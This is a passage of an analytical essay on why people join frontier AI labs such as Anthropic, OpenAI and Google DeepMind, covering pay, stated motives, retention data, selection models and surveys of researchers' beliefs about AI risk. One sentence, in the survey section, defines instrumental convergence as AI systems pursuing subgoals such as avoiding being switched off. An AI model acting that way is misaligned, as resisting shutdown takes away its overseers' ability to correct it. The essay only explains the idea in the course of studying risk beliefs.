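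Other students had concerns but may have applied without knowing about the conduct in question. Depending on the issue, between 50% and 83% of those whose applications seemed to conflict with their concerns had some awareness of the examples. Even a well-informed applicant to Amazon could reasonably expect to work on something other than its military contracts, and several students said their decision would depend on the specific job. One said of two companies, "If either directly developed arms I would feel differently". The survey is therefore better evidence of how students explain an indirect connection to the military than of who would join an arms company.

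Some respondents also cited need. Canadian students in particular described being desperate for experience, and one respondent was willing to take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. A poor job market worsens the outside option in the wage model, so jobs that raise moral concerns attract a less selected group, but one that includes more people with a motive to rationalize their work.

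### From an opinion to a job

RAND asked engineers how comfortable they were with military uses of AI, whereas CSET asked whether they would work on such projects. The answers can differ because an engineer may approve of a missile defense system but have no interest in building one, or may dislike a project but join it because the problem is interesting. CSET describes its question as a measure of behavior, but engineers can say yes to a hypothetical contract without committing to any work.

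Applications are closer to behavior than stated concerns are, and they show how weakly a concern can predict a choice. After reading about a company's conduct, only 55% of the students who had applied despite a relevant concern said they were now less likely to apply for jobs there. About a fifth of those who would not change their decision said the prestige and salary outweighed their ethical concerns. An application also may not lead to a job, since many of these students will get no offer and others may turn one down.

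CSET's experiment also left out the salary, which makes its 42% hard to interpret. One American student told Abdalla and colleagues that applying to a company depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me". That student would count as an objector in a survey about comfort but might still join a well-funded defense company.

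## What draws people to frontier AI labs

When a salary is large enough to overcome an engineer's scruples, it is hard to tell what else attracted them. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, found that Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models, was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers. Employees also receive shares. Yet people at frontier labs usually cite science, progress or safety as their reasons for working there.

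Nobody seems to have published a survey asking people at frontier AI labs why they joined. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has invited staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to take a survey about raising concerns at work, but it does not cover motives. The evidence therefore comes from interviews, public statements and records of who moved where.

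### Five motives for taking the same job

People may join a frontier AI lab because the research is fascinating, because AI could cure diseases, because they want to make a dangerous technology safer, or because of the money and status. They may also believe that rivals will build the technology anyway. This belief removes a reason to refuse the job but doesn't make it attractive, so it usually works together with one of the other four motives.

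Accepting the offer reveals little, because all five motives favor it. An observer learns more when circumstances set one motive against the rest.

| Motive | Behavior that would reveal it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific interest | Leaving for lower pay when the lab restricts research or publication | A quarrel with new managers |
| Benefit to the world | Moving to duller work that would help more people | Burnout |
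| Making AI safer | Turning down better-paid work on more capable models, or leaving a lab that neglects safety | The prestige of safety work among friends |
| Money and status | Taking the best offer whoever makes it, or leaving once the shares are sold | A plan to give the money away |
| Belief that rivals will build it anyway | Stopping when rivals stop, or campaigning for a halt that binds everyone | A change of mind about the danger |

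No AI race has yet ended in a way that would test the belief about rivals. The closest precedent is Los Alamos, where almost everyone kept working after it became clear that the German bomb project had ended.

### How common non-monetary motives are

Lab researchers who say they don't work mainly for money are not unusual. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the study. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, while a third mainly valued the work itself, 23% the social contact and 17% the recognition. These shares were similar across income levels and occupations.

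If three-quarters of a lab's researchers said that something other than pay mattered most to them, they would resemble workers in general. The survey cannot show whether they differ in more specific ways, because its largest category combines purpose, learning and contributing to society. That category would include both a curious researcher and one who wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

Jacobs also asked what guaranteed income, as a share of current salary, would persuade people to quit. The median was 80% among those who valued the work itself and 70% among those who valued the pay. After adjusting for income, occupation and other characteristics, the average gap was about two percentage points, or five to six when the estimate accounted for people who refused even 120%. People's stated reasons for working are thus only loosely related to the income they say would make them quit. A researcher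 could sincerely put the mission first and still respond to money much as other people do.

### What the founders said

DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Their motto, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, combined scientific interest with expected benefit. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who studies the culture of AI researchers, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the founders had no product or business plan and refused to commercialize their work. They were running out of money when Luke Nosek, an investor who believed AGI was possible, backed them. People mainly interested in getting rich would probably have chosen a business that was easier to finance.

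In December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a financial return. In private, they put more emphasis on rivals. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

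Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI, and *7 frustrierte Ex-OpenAI-Angestellte gehen an die Börse* (Lercher, 2026) describes them as frustrated with it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said they all believed that models would keep improving as they grew, but that growth alone would not make them safe. When Anthropic listed on the stock exchange in November 2026, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

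The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Fore puts Amodei's at $15.5 billion, so keeping the promise would leave him about $3 billion. This is some evidence that they are not motivated by personal spending, but a person can give away money and keep power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, concludes that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely.

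### What people say about joining

Sun interviewed researchers at frontier labs for about an hour each, off the record. Most expected AI to destroy many jobs within a few years, and Sun asked why they were building it. The most common answer was that the benefits, such as an end to disease and much cheaper goods, would justify the disruption. Many also thought a rival would build it if they did not. Some added that they might as well get a share of the proceeds.

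Some young people seek lab jobs because they worry that once AI does most of the work, people who own no part of an AI company will have no economic leverage. Sun treats talk of a "permanent underclass" as partly a joke, but says it affects where people choose to work. A friend in a doctoral program at Berkeley told Sun that about half the students in their year planned to graduate early to take lab jobs.

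A few influential people told Sun they did not care whether humans stayed in charge, or even preferred that AI take over. Sun considers this view uncommon inside the labs. Qureshi, who conducted the interview in June 2026, also attributes it to a smaller group. Sun spoke to friends, acquaintances and strangers and gives no counts, so the interviews are better evidence of which motives exist than of how common they are.

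In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the written principles behind it, and he published an unusually detailed account of his reasons. He thought that AI had a serious chance of destroying humanity, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor any other developer had an adequate plan. He still took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He thought Anthropic's overall effect on the world was positive, though he was less confident of this than he wanted to be, and he did not think his decision depended on it.

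When a reader objected to his taking shares, Carlsmith replied that he would accept them for now, partly to make donations but also for security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He acknowledged that the shares could bias him. He also looked forward to seeing up close a process he had long written about from a distance. His account includes curiosity, benefit, safety and money, so it may be a mistake to look for a researcher's one "real" motive.

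Others have changed employers over safety concerns. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and took an almost identical safety post at Anthropic, as Fortune (2024) reported. One would expect this move if he cared how seriously his employer took safety, though it did not require him to give up working at a well-funded lab. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, and resigned that September.

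### How far to trust these accounts

Founders use their reasons for starting a lab to recruit staff and raise money. *The State of AI* argues that talking about human extinction did Anthropic little harm for years and set it apart from competitors. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus, where misleading investors carries legal liability. Each version suits its audience, so the difference between them does not show which one the founders believe.

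Contracts have also restricted what former staff could say. Until 2024, OpenAI let departing employees keep shares they had already earned only if they signed a promise not to criticize the company, The Information reports. A polite farewell from that period is therefore weak evidence that someone left on good terms. Refusing to sign is much better evidence of conviction. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's wealth, according to AIWI.

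Even honest people may misjudge their own motives. One Anthropic employee wrote, in response to Carlsmith, that they almost never thought about the value of their shares when arguing for costly safety measures. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Both could be right, because a person can feel no temptation and still find the arguments for continuing a little more convincing than they otherwise would.

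Public accounts of why people join frontier AI labs probably understate the role of money. Carlsmith wrote that he wanted money for himself as well as for charity, though he gained nothing by saying so, and Sun's interviewees mentioned securing their own future when speaking anonymously. These admissions deserve more trust than flattering statements because they make the speaker look worse. Public accounts are good evidence that a person has considered a reason and thinks it respectable, but poor evidence of how much it influenced the decision.

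### "Better us than someone less careful"

Carlsmith thinks that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that someone else may build it otherwise. Many lab employees hold some version of this view. As a case for joining a particular lab, it needs five premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever this lab does.
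2. The outcome will be safer if a careful lab is among the leaders.
3. This lab is more careful than its rivals and will stay that way.
4. The gain in safety outweighs the harm of adding a strong competitor.
5. The person joining will do more good there than elsewhere.

The prediction that someone will build it anyway is partly self-fulfilling. If each lab continues only because the others do, an agreement could stop them all. Carlsmith replied that some competitors seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so one lab's restraint would not change their course. This defends Anthropic against the demand that it stop alone, but it is no reason to oppose an enforceable halt that binds everyone, which Carlsmith supports in principle. Someone who argues that others will build it anyway but fights every attempt at a joint halt probably has another motive.

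A careful lab could help even without leading the field, for instance by publishing evidence of danger or showing that a strict safety test is practical. Critics doubt that such work inside a lab has much effect. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to join a frontier lab, argues that most safety work at the labs "enables or excuses continued scaling" and leaves the hard problems unsolved. The dispute is hard to settle because a technique that makes a model more obedient makes it both safer and easier to sell.

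OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that a lab will stay careful. It began as a more public-spirited alternative to Google, but Anthropic's founders left it within about five years, and Leike later accused it of neglecting safety. Staff at all three companies can find the "better us" argument persuasive, though at most one company can be more careful than the other two. Carlsmith is wary of plans that depend on Anthropic making choices that would cripple its business.

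A simple model shows why being more careful is not enough. Let g be how much lower the risk of catastrophe is if the careful lab leads, q the probability that it does lead, and h the risk it adds by making everyone hurry. If leading is the only way it can help, its entry reduces the total risk only when

q × g > h

Suppose a careful lab would cut the risk by 10 percentage points if it led the field, and has a one-in-four chance of leading. On average, that reduces the risk by 2.5 points. If the lab also adds competition that raises the risk by 3 points, the world is worse off, however good the lab's intentions. Nobody can measure these quantities well, which leaves room for wishful thinking. Carlsmith said he felt worse about a world without Anthropic, but noted that the comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise be doing.

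People considering a job at a frontier lab also have to ask who would take it if they declined. If the lab would hire someone nearly as good, joining adds little to the harm from making models more capable or to the benefit of safety work. The benefit is largest when someone has rare skills or would raise objections that the next candidate wouldn't. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) gave 80,000 Hours' overall view as "it's complicated" and wrote that the answer depends on the role and the company. Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite also worrying that it was absorbing too many of the people who care about safety, leaving fewer at nonprofits, in government and at other labs.

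In the second Zurich experiment, many averse participants refused the harmful job even though taking it was certain to reduce the harm. The case for joining a lab is much less certain, so people who accept it may be unusually confident in it, unusually comfortable with taking part, or both.

### The bidding of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta began hiring for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Sun mentions packages of $100 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He said his employees were staying anyway.

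Some researchers moved to Meta, including the three who had opened OpenAI's office in Zurich. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down an offer from Meta that The Wall Street Journal put at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed that description. He joined Meta a few months later. Other recruits soon left Meta, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

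Anthropic researchers who turned down Meta may have stayed out of loyalty or because they expected Anthropic's shares to soar, so their refusal alone doesn't show that they put the mission before money. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and at its offering price in November 2026 it was worth about $1.1 trillion.

A reporter in The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent* considers ideology and mission stronger motives than pay. That may be true of moves between labs. When every offer would make them rich, researchers can choose for other reasons, including access to computing power and influence over what gets built, according to Axios. But the people making these moves have already decided to work at a frontier lab. Money could matter much more in the earlier choice between a lab and a university, as it apparently did for some of the young people Sun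 met.

### Who stays

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported that Anthropic kept its staff better than the other large AI companies. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If Anthropic hired 200 people in that period, four more departures would have erased its lead over DeepMind, so chance could explain that lead more easily than the 13-point gap with OpenAI.

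SignalFire also found that moves between labs favored Anthropic, by a ratio of eight to one against OpenAI and almost 11 to one against DeepMind. If these ratios compare numbers of people, differences in company size explain part of them, because a larger lab has more people who could leave. SignalFire acknowledged that some of the imbalance was to be expected.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports later data on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Fast growth inflates this ratio. A rough correction is to divide a company's growth rate by its ratio minus one, which gives departures as a share of staff at the start of the year. Average growth since 2022 was 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, which gives an estimate of about 7 departures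 per 100 staff at Anthropic and about 21 at OpenAI.

People seem to stay longer at Anthropic, but mission is only one possible reason. Another is that many employees were new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) gives an investor's estimate that half of them had been there for nine months or less. A third is that employees had shares that were rising quickly in value.

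DeepMind is a test case for whether scientific interest draws people to frontier labs. By 2025 it had tightened its publishing rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers, and was pushing staff towards work on Google's products. One former engineer told Nolan that everyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab". By the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind was hiring about two specialists for each one who left, down from about 12 in 2023.

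Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also build commercial products. If frustrated curiosity were the main cause, many should have gone to universities or started research companies instead. Some did start companies, including David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Current and former staff told Nolan that cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public mattered too.

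### After Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026, changed its employees' financial reasons to stay. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), about 5,300 employees held shares worth a combined $232 billion. That is an average of about $44 million each, although early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

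Anthropic's employees cannot sell all their shares at once when the company goes public. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former employees, together with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Insiders can sell more in stages from December 15, and the last restrictions will take about a year to expire. These limits are a weak reason to keep working at Anthropic, because people who leave can wait for the same dates. Employees have a much stronger reason to stay if they would forfeit shares they have not yet earned by resigning.

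The listing may also change who applies. Someone who joined in 2024 could hope their shares would multiply in value before the public could buy any. A recruit in 2027 will receive shares that anyone can buy, so Anthropic may lose some of its appeal to people who want to get rich quickly. Amodei had reportedly worried about attracting such people, and by August 2026 the company was asking candidates how they would feel if it gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

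Palazzolo raised the question of who will leave in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, and it is still too early to tell. Jacobs' survey suggests that departures will be hard to interpret. In it, 79% of people who worked mainly for pay said they would choose leisure or travel if they had a guaranteed income and no job, while 55% of those who worked for status said they would start a business or look for another job. A researcher who sells their shares and founds a start-up may want recognition more than money, or may have a scientific idea that Anthropic would not fund.

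A more informative test would compare employees who have earned all of their shares with similar colleagues who still have many to earn. If the first group leaves much faster once it can sell, money was keeping people there. If both groups leave at the same rate, something else was keeping them, which could as easily be status or curiosity as concern for safety.

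## Beliefs about AI risk and who joins

Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. People who reached the opposite conclusion mostly work elsewhere, so the company's staff are selected partly by their beliefs. If the people who join are those who thought joining would do good, their agreement is weak evidence that it does, even when all of them are honest and unselfish.

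### How a harmful job can look good to everyone who takes it

Suppose that joining a frontier lab has a true value of −1, meaning it does harm. Nobody can observe this value, so each candidate estimates it. The estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates join if their estimate is above zero.

A candidate who made no error would estimate the value at −1 and stay away. Only candidates who overestimate it by more than 1 get an estimate above zero and join. If errors follow a bell curve, about 16% of candidates do this. They overestimate by 1.53 on average, so their average estimate is +0.53. The 84% who stay away have an average estimate of −1.29.

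For any true value v, the share who join is Φ(v), the proportion of a standard bell curve below v. The average estimate among those who join is

v + φ(v) ÷ Φ(v)

where φ(v) is the height of the curve at v.

| True value of joining | Share who join | Average estimate of those who join |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (harmful) | 16% | +0.53 |
| 0 (no effect) | 50% | +0.80 |
| +1 (beneficial) | 84% | +1.29 |

In all three cases, everyone on staff thinks that joining helps. Their average estimate rises by only 0.76 as the true effect of joining goes from harmful to beneficial, while the share of people who join rises from 16% to 84%. An outsider would therefore learn more from how many suitable people turned the job down than from how strongly the staff believe that joining helps. However, a lab can count the people who reject its offers but not those who never apply.

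High pay weakens this kind of selection. If the salary is worth 1 to everyone, people join whenever they put the value of joining above −1. Half of the candidates join, and their average estimate is −0.20. The lab then has more private doubters, and its staff's opinions are closer to those of people outside.

The model also assumes that people's errors are independent. If most candidates read the same few essays about AI, their errors will be similar, and even the share who join becomes a poor guide to the truth.

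### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examined a related problem, which arises when several agents who want only the common good can each undertake an initiative that would affect all the others. The unilateralist's curse is that if each agent acts on their own judgment, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because it takes only one agent who overestimates its value.

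Suppose four groups of founders could each start a lab that would do harm of size 1, and their estimates vary as before. Each group has a 16% chance of going ahead, but the chance that at least one does is 50%, rising to 82% with ten groups. The curse fits founding a lab better than joining one, since a single optimistic engineer cannot staff a company. But a lab that needs only a small share of the qualified people can fill its jobs with those who also underestimate the harm.

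*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse, a similar effect in auctions. The winning bidder valued the item more than anyone else did, which is a reason to suspect they overpaid. Someone with a job offer can reason the same way. Three equally well-informed friends might estimate the value of joining a lab at +0.5, −1.2 and −2.3. Their average is −1, so none of them should join. But if each trusts only their own estimate, the first friend joins and finds that all of their new colleagues also had positive estimates.

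Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that they concede the historical record doesn't support the principle. Rotblat's case is a problem for it, since deferring to his colleagues would have kept him at Los Alamos. Averaging works for the three friends because they are equally well informed and have no motive to deceive themselves. Rotblat could not assume the same of people who were curious to see the bomb work.

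### Thinking AI dangerous and joining anyway

It would be easy to conclude that labs fill up with people who think AI is safe. But candidates in the model select themselves on whether their own joining helps, and someone can think AI very dangerous and still expect to help. The value that a person sees in joining can be written as

B + r × p × L

where p is the probability of a catastrophe, L is how bad it would be, and r is the fraction of the risk that the person's work would remove. If the work adds to the risk, r is negative. B is the good that the person expects to do apart from any catastrophe, minus the good they could do in another job.

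A capabilities researcher, who works on making models more powerful, might expect to speed up medicine, so B is 1, but also to raise the risk by a hundredth of its level. That effect is far too large for one person, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If L is 1,000, joining is worth 1 − 10p, which is positive for someone who puts p at 5% and negative for someone who puts it at 20%. Joining breaks even at 10%, so people with lower estimates join.

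A safety researcher may reason in the opposite direction. Suppose they could do more ordinary good elsewhere, so B is −1, but expect to reduce the risk by a hundredth if they join. Joining is then worth −1 + 10p, so only people who put the danger above 10% take the job. A capabilities researcher who accepts the "better us" argument has a positive B and a positive r, so they join at any level of danger.

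| Group | Belief that leads to the choice | Predicted estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities staff who think their work adds risk | The benefits outweigh the danger | Lower than average |
| Capabilities staff who think their lab makes AI safer | Rivals would be more careless | Anything, including very high |
| Safety staff | The danger is large, and work inside a lab can reduce it | Higher than average |
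| People who stay away | There is little danger to work on, or joining would add to it | Widely spread |

Capabilities and safety staff are both likely to believe that AI will soon be very powerful. People who expect it to remain a modest tool foresee neither great benefits nor a catastrophe, so they have less reason to care who builds it. Expecting rapid progress also raises estimates of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that a deadly AI catastrophe was five times as likely in a world of rapid progress as in one of slow progress. Lab staff could therefore give higher risk estimates than other researchers just because they expect faster progress, even if both groups would agree on the danger at any given speed.

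### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

The most direct test of these predictions is a small survey. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and the 111 who responded rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
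| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were much more worried than the rest, as the model predicts. They were also more likely to think that existing methods could lead to AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

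However, the published percentages imply only about eight safety researchers and 14 people in industry. Every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Even so, a gap of 2 points on whether the risks are overstated is too large to dismiss as chance. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3 points. Chance could easily explain the much smaller gap between industry and academia.

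Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. The industry respondents could have worked at any company that uses machine learning, so they are a poor stand-in for capabilities staff at a frontier lab. The industry respondents also disagreed more strongly than the other two groups with the claim that safety work wastes time.

Field suggests that many experts are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. Only 21% of the experts surveyed knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The handful of safety researchers could account for most of that correlation. If they were 1.5 standard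 deviations more familiar with the idea than everyone else, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18.

The same survey included a better test of whether knowledge changes minds. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the warnings had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, and people may still have learned something from spending years on a question. But the result gives little support to the idea that skeptics would agree with safety researchers if someone explained the arguments to them.

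### AI researchers and the public

Larger surveys of AI researchers in general provide a baseline for judging lab staff. The most cited survey reached 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of the 1,321 who estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A minority with high estimates pulled the mean up, so researchers share no single view that lab staff can be compared with.

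Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the survey framed its question. Another survey, which instead asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, gives a different impression. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes that survey, and the answer given in its title is "Our survey suggests not". The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may worry more about a harm they consider certain.

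The UCL survey also found that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). In the model, a person who thinks AGI will arrive anyway expects their own work to add little risk, so r is close to zero and they decide based on the benefits. Such optimists should be common among capabilities staff. On an unrelated question, 25% of researchers in industry said companies may train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics sided with the public. The difference between industry and the public is small, and researchers in industry had an interest in the answer.

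More recent results suggest widespread unease about the speed of AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The American public has similar views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly.

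SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. If those answers are taken literally, the public is far more pessimistic than AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5%. The gap could mean that optimists go into AI research, or that researchers know better. It could also come from the poll's wording, since "somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning and people can choose it without having a number in mind.

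Both surveys of researchers are limited as evidence about frontier labs. According to Field, the 2023 survey recruited people who had published papers at a leading machine learning conference. As labs restrict publication, this method will miss more of their staff.

### What people inside the labs say

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of frontier lab staff about the dangers of AI. Individual employees have said a lot about them, particularly since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, responded that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He considered the risk from current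 models low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026).

Hubinger's figure is at least twice the median in the 2023 survey, even though it covers only ten years and the survey's question set no deadline. But it is below the survey's mean, so many researchers outside the labs gave higher figures. He is also a safety researcher, and the model predicts high estimates for that group.

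People at labs other than Anthropic are also concerned. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, yet he has just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His choice would be puzzling if people joined labs only because they thought AI was safe, but it makes sense if he expects to reduce the danger by being there.

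Capabilities researchers have expressed concern too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond human understanding or control. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They also said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, which fits the belief that rivals would build AI anyway.

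Signers gave up little by signing, and we can't tell from the letter what typical employees think. Even if every signer had worked at Anthropic, they would have been fewer than a quarter of the employees who held its shares in November. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, had no opinion or disliked open letters.

The balance of beliefs may differ between companies. TechSpot quotes Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. If Coxon is right, OpenAI has more staff who join because they see little danger, and Anthropic has more who accept the "better us" argument. However, one former employee's impression is weak evidence about thousands of people.

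### Knowledge, incentives and social pressure

Insiders' beliefs may also come from what they see at work, not only from selection. Axios argues that people should take the warnings seriously because lab staff see models that the public has not. This is a good reason to listen to staff about what AI can do and how fast it is improving, but a weaker reason to defer to them about whether working at a lab helps, since they cannot learn from an unreleased model what a rival company would do in their absence.

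Experience could still correct mistaken beliefs about joining. Suppose everyone who joined the harmful lab in the first example makes an independent, equally accurate second estimate after a year and averages it with the first. The second estimates average −1, so the staff's average estimate falls from +0.53 to −0.24, and about two-thirds of them now think joining was a mistake. The beliefs of people who stay after such a review are better evidence than those of new recruits. But staff rarely get an independent second look, because they discuss the question with colleagues who also chose to be there. Some who change their minds will also stay for the money.

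Money could also change what people believe. Someone with valuable shares in a lab has a reason to conclude that AI is safe. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Senior employees probably also own more shares, so his observation counts against a strong financial bias. However, his remark is an impression, and the company's earliest recruits may have been unusually worried when they joined.

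A bias could be harder to notice if it affected r, the belief that one's own work helps. An employee could sincerely put the risk of extinction at 10% and still be too ready to believe that their lab reduces it. That belief justifies keeping the job even without a low estimate of the danger. Surveys that measure only the perceived probability of catastrophe cannot detect this bias.

Critics suspect a different financial motive. They think Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favor them. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence is some evidence against this, because it was an awkward thing to tell investors weeks before the company's listing. But he was not a disinterested witness, since a safety researcher's work seems more important when the danger is greater.

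Colleagues and friends may influence beliefs as much as money does. Richard Ngo, quoted in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, argues that the AI safety community made taking AGI seriously a requirement for being "a serious and good person". Ngo thinks many people at Anthropic, some at OpenAI and a few at DeepMind share this outlook. If so, a newcomer to Anthropic might adopt it to fit in, or might have held it for years and joined because others there shared it. Either would produce the same difference between the companies.

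Academics face the opposite pressure. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes how the field became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", when earlier promises had damaged its reputation. Academics' lower concern in Field's survey may therefore partly reflect a professional habit of discounting predictions. The same essay mentions researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon but seem to live as before, so even a firm belief about AI doesn't always affect what someone does for a living.

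Safety researchers' agreement that AI is dangerous should be discounted in the same way as lab staff's agreement that joining helps, because people who see little danger have no reason to enter the field. A subject that gets attention can also attract worried people very quickly. Audience members at the Harvard event had only chosen to attend a discussion, yet before it began their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between that figure and the researchers' 16.2% partly to who came, and also to differences in wording and answer format and to more than two years of AI progress.

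This problem affects surveys of AI researchers in general less, because most people probably don't choose machine learning because of their views about extinction. But someone who was convinced at 20 that AI would be disastrous may have studied something else, and no survey of AI researchers would include them.

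## How job adverts, pay offers and hiring rules change who joins

Candidates judge whether a job does good partly from what the employer tells them about it. An employer can change who applies by changing the advert or the pay, and its hiring rules then determine which applicants it can take. The best experiments on this come from public services in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia, where researchers persuaded employers to advertise the same job in different ways.

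### Three experiments with pay and careers

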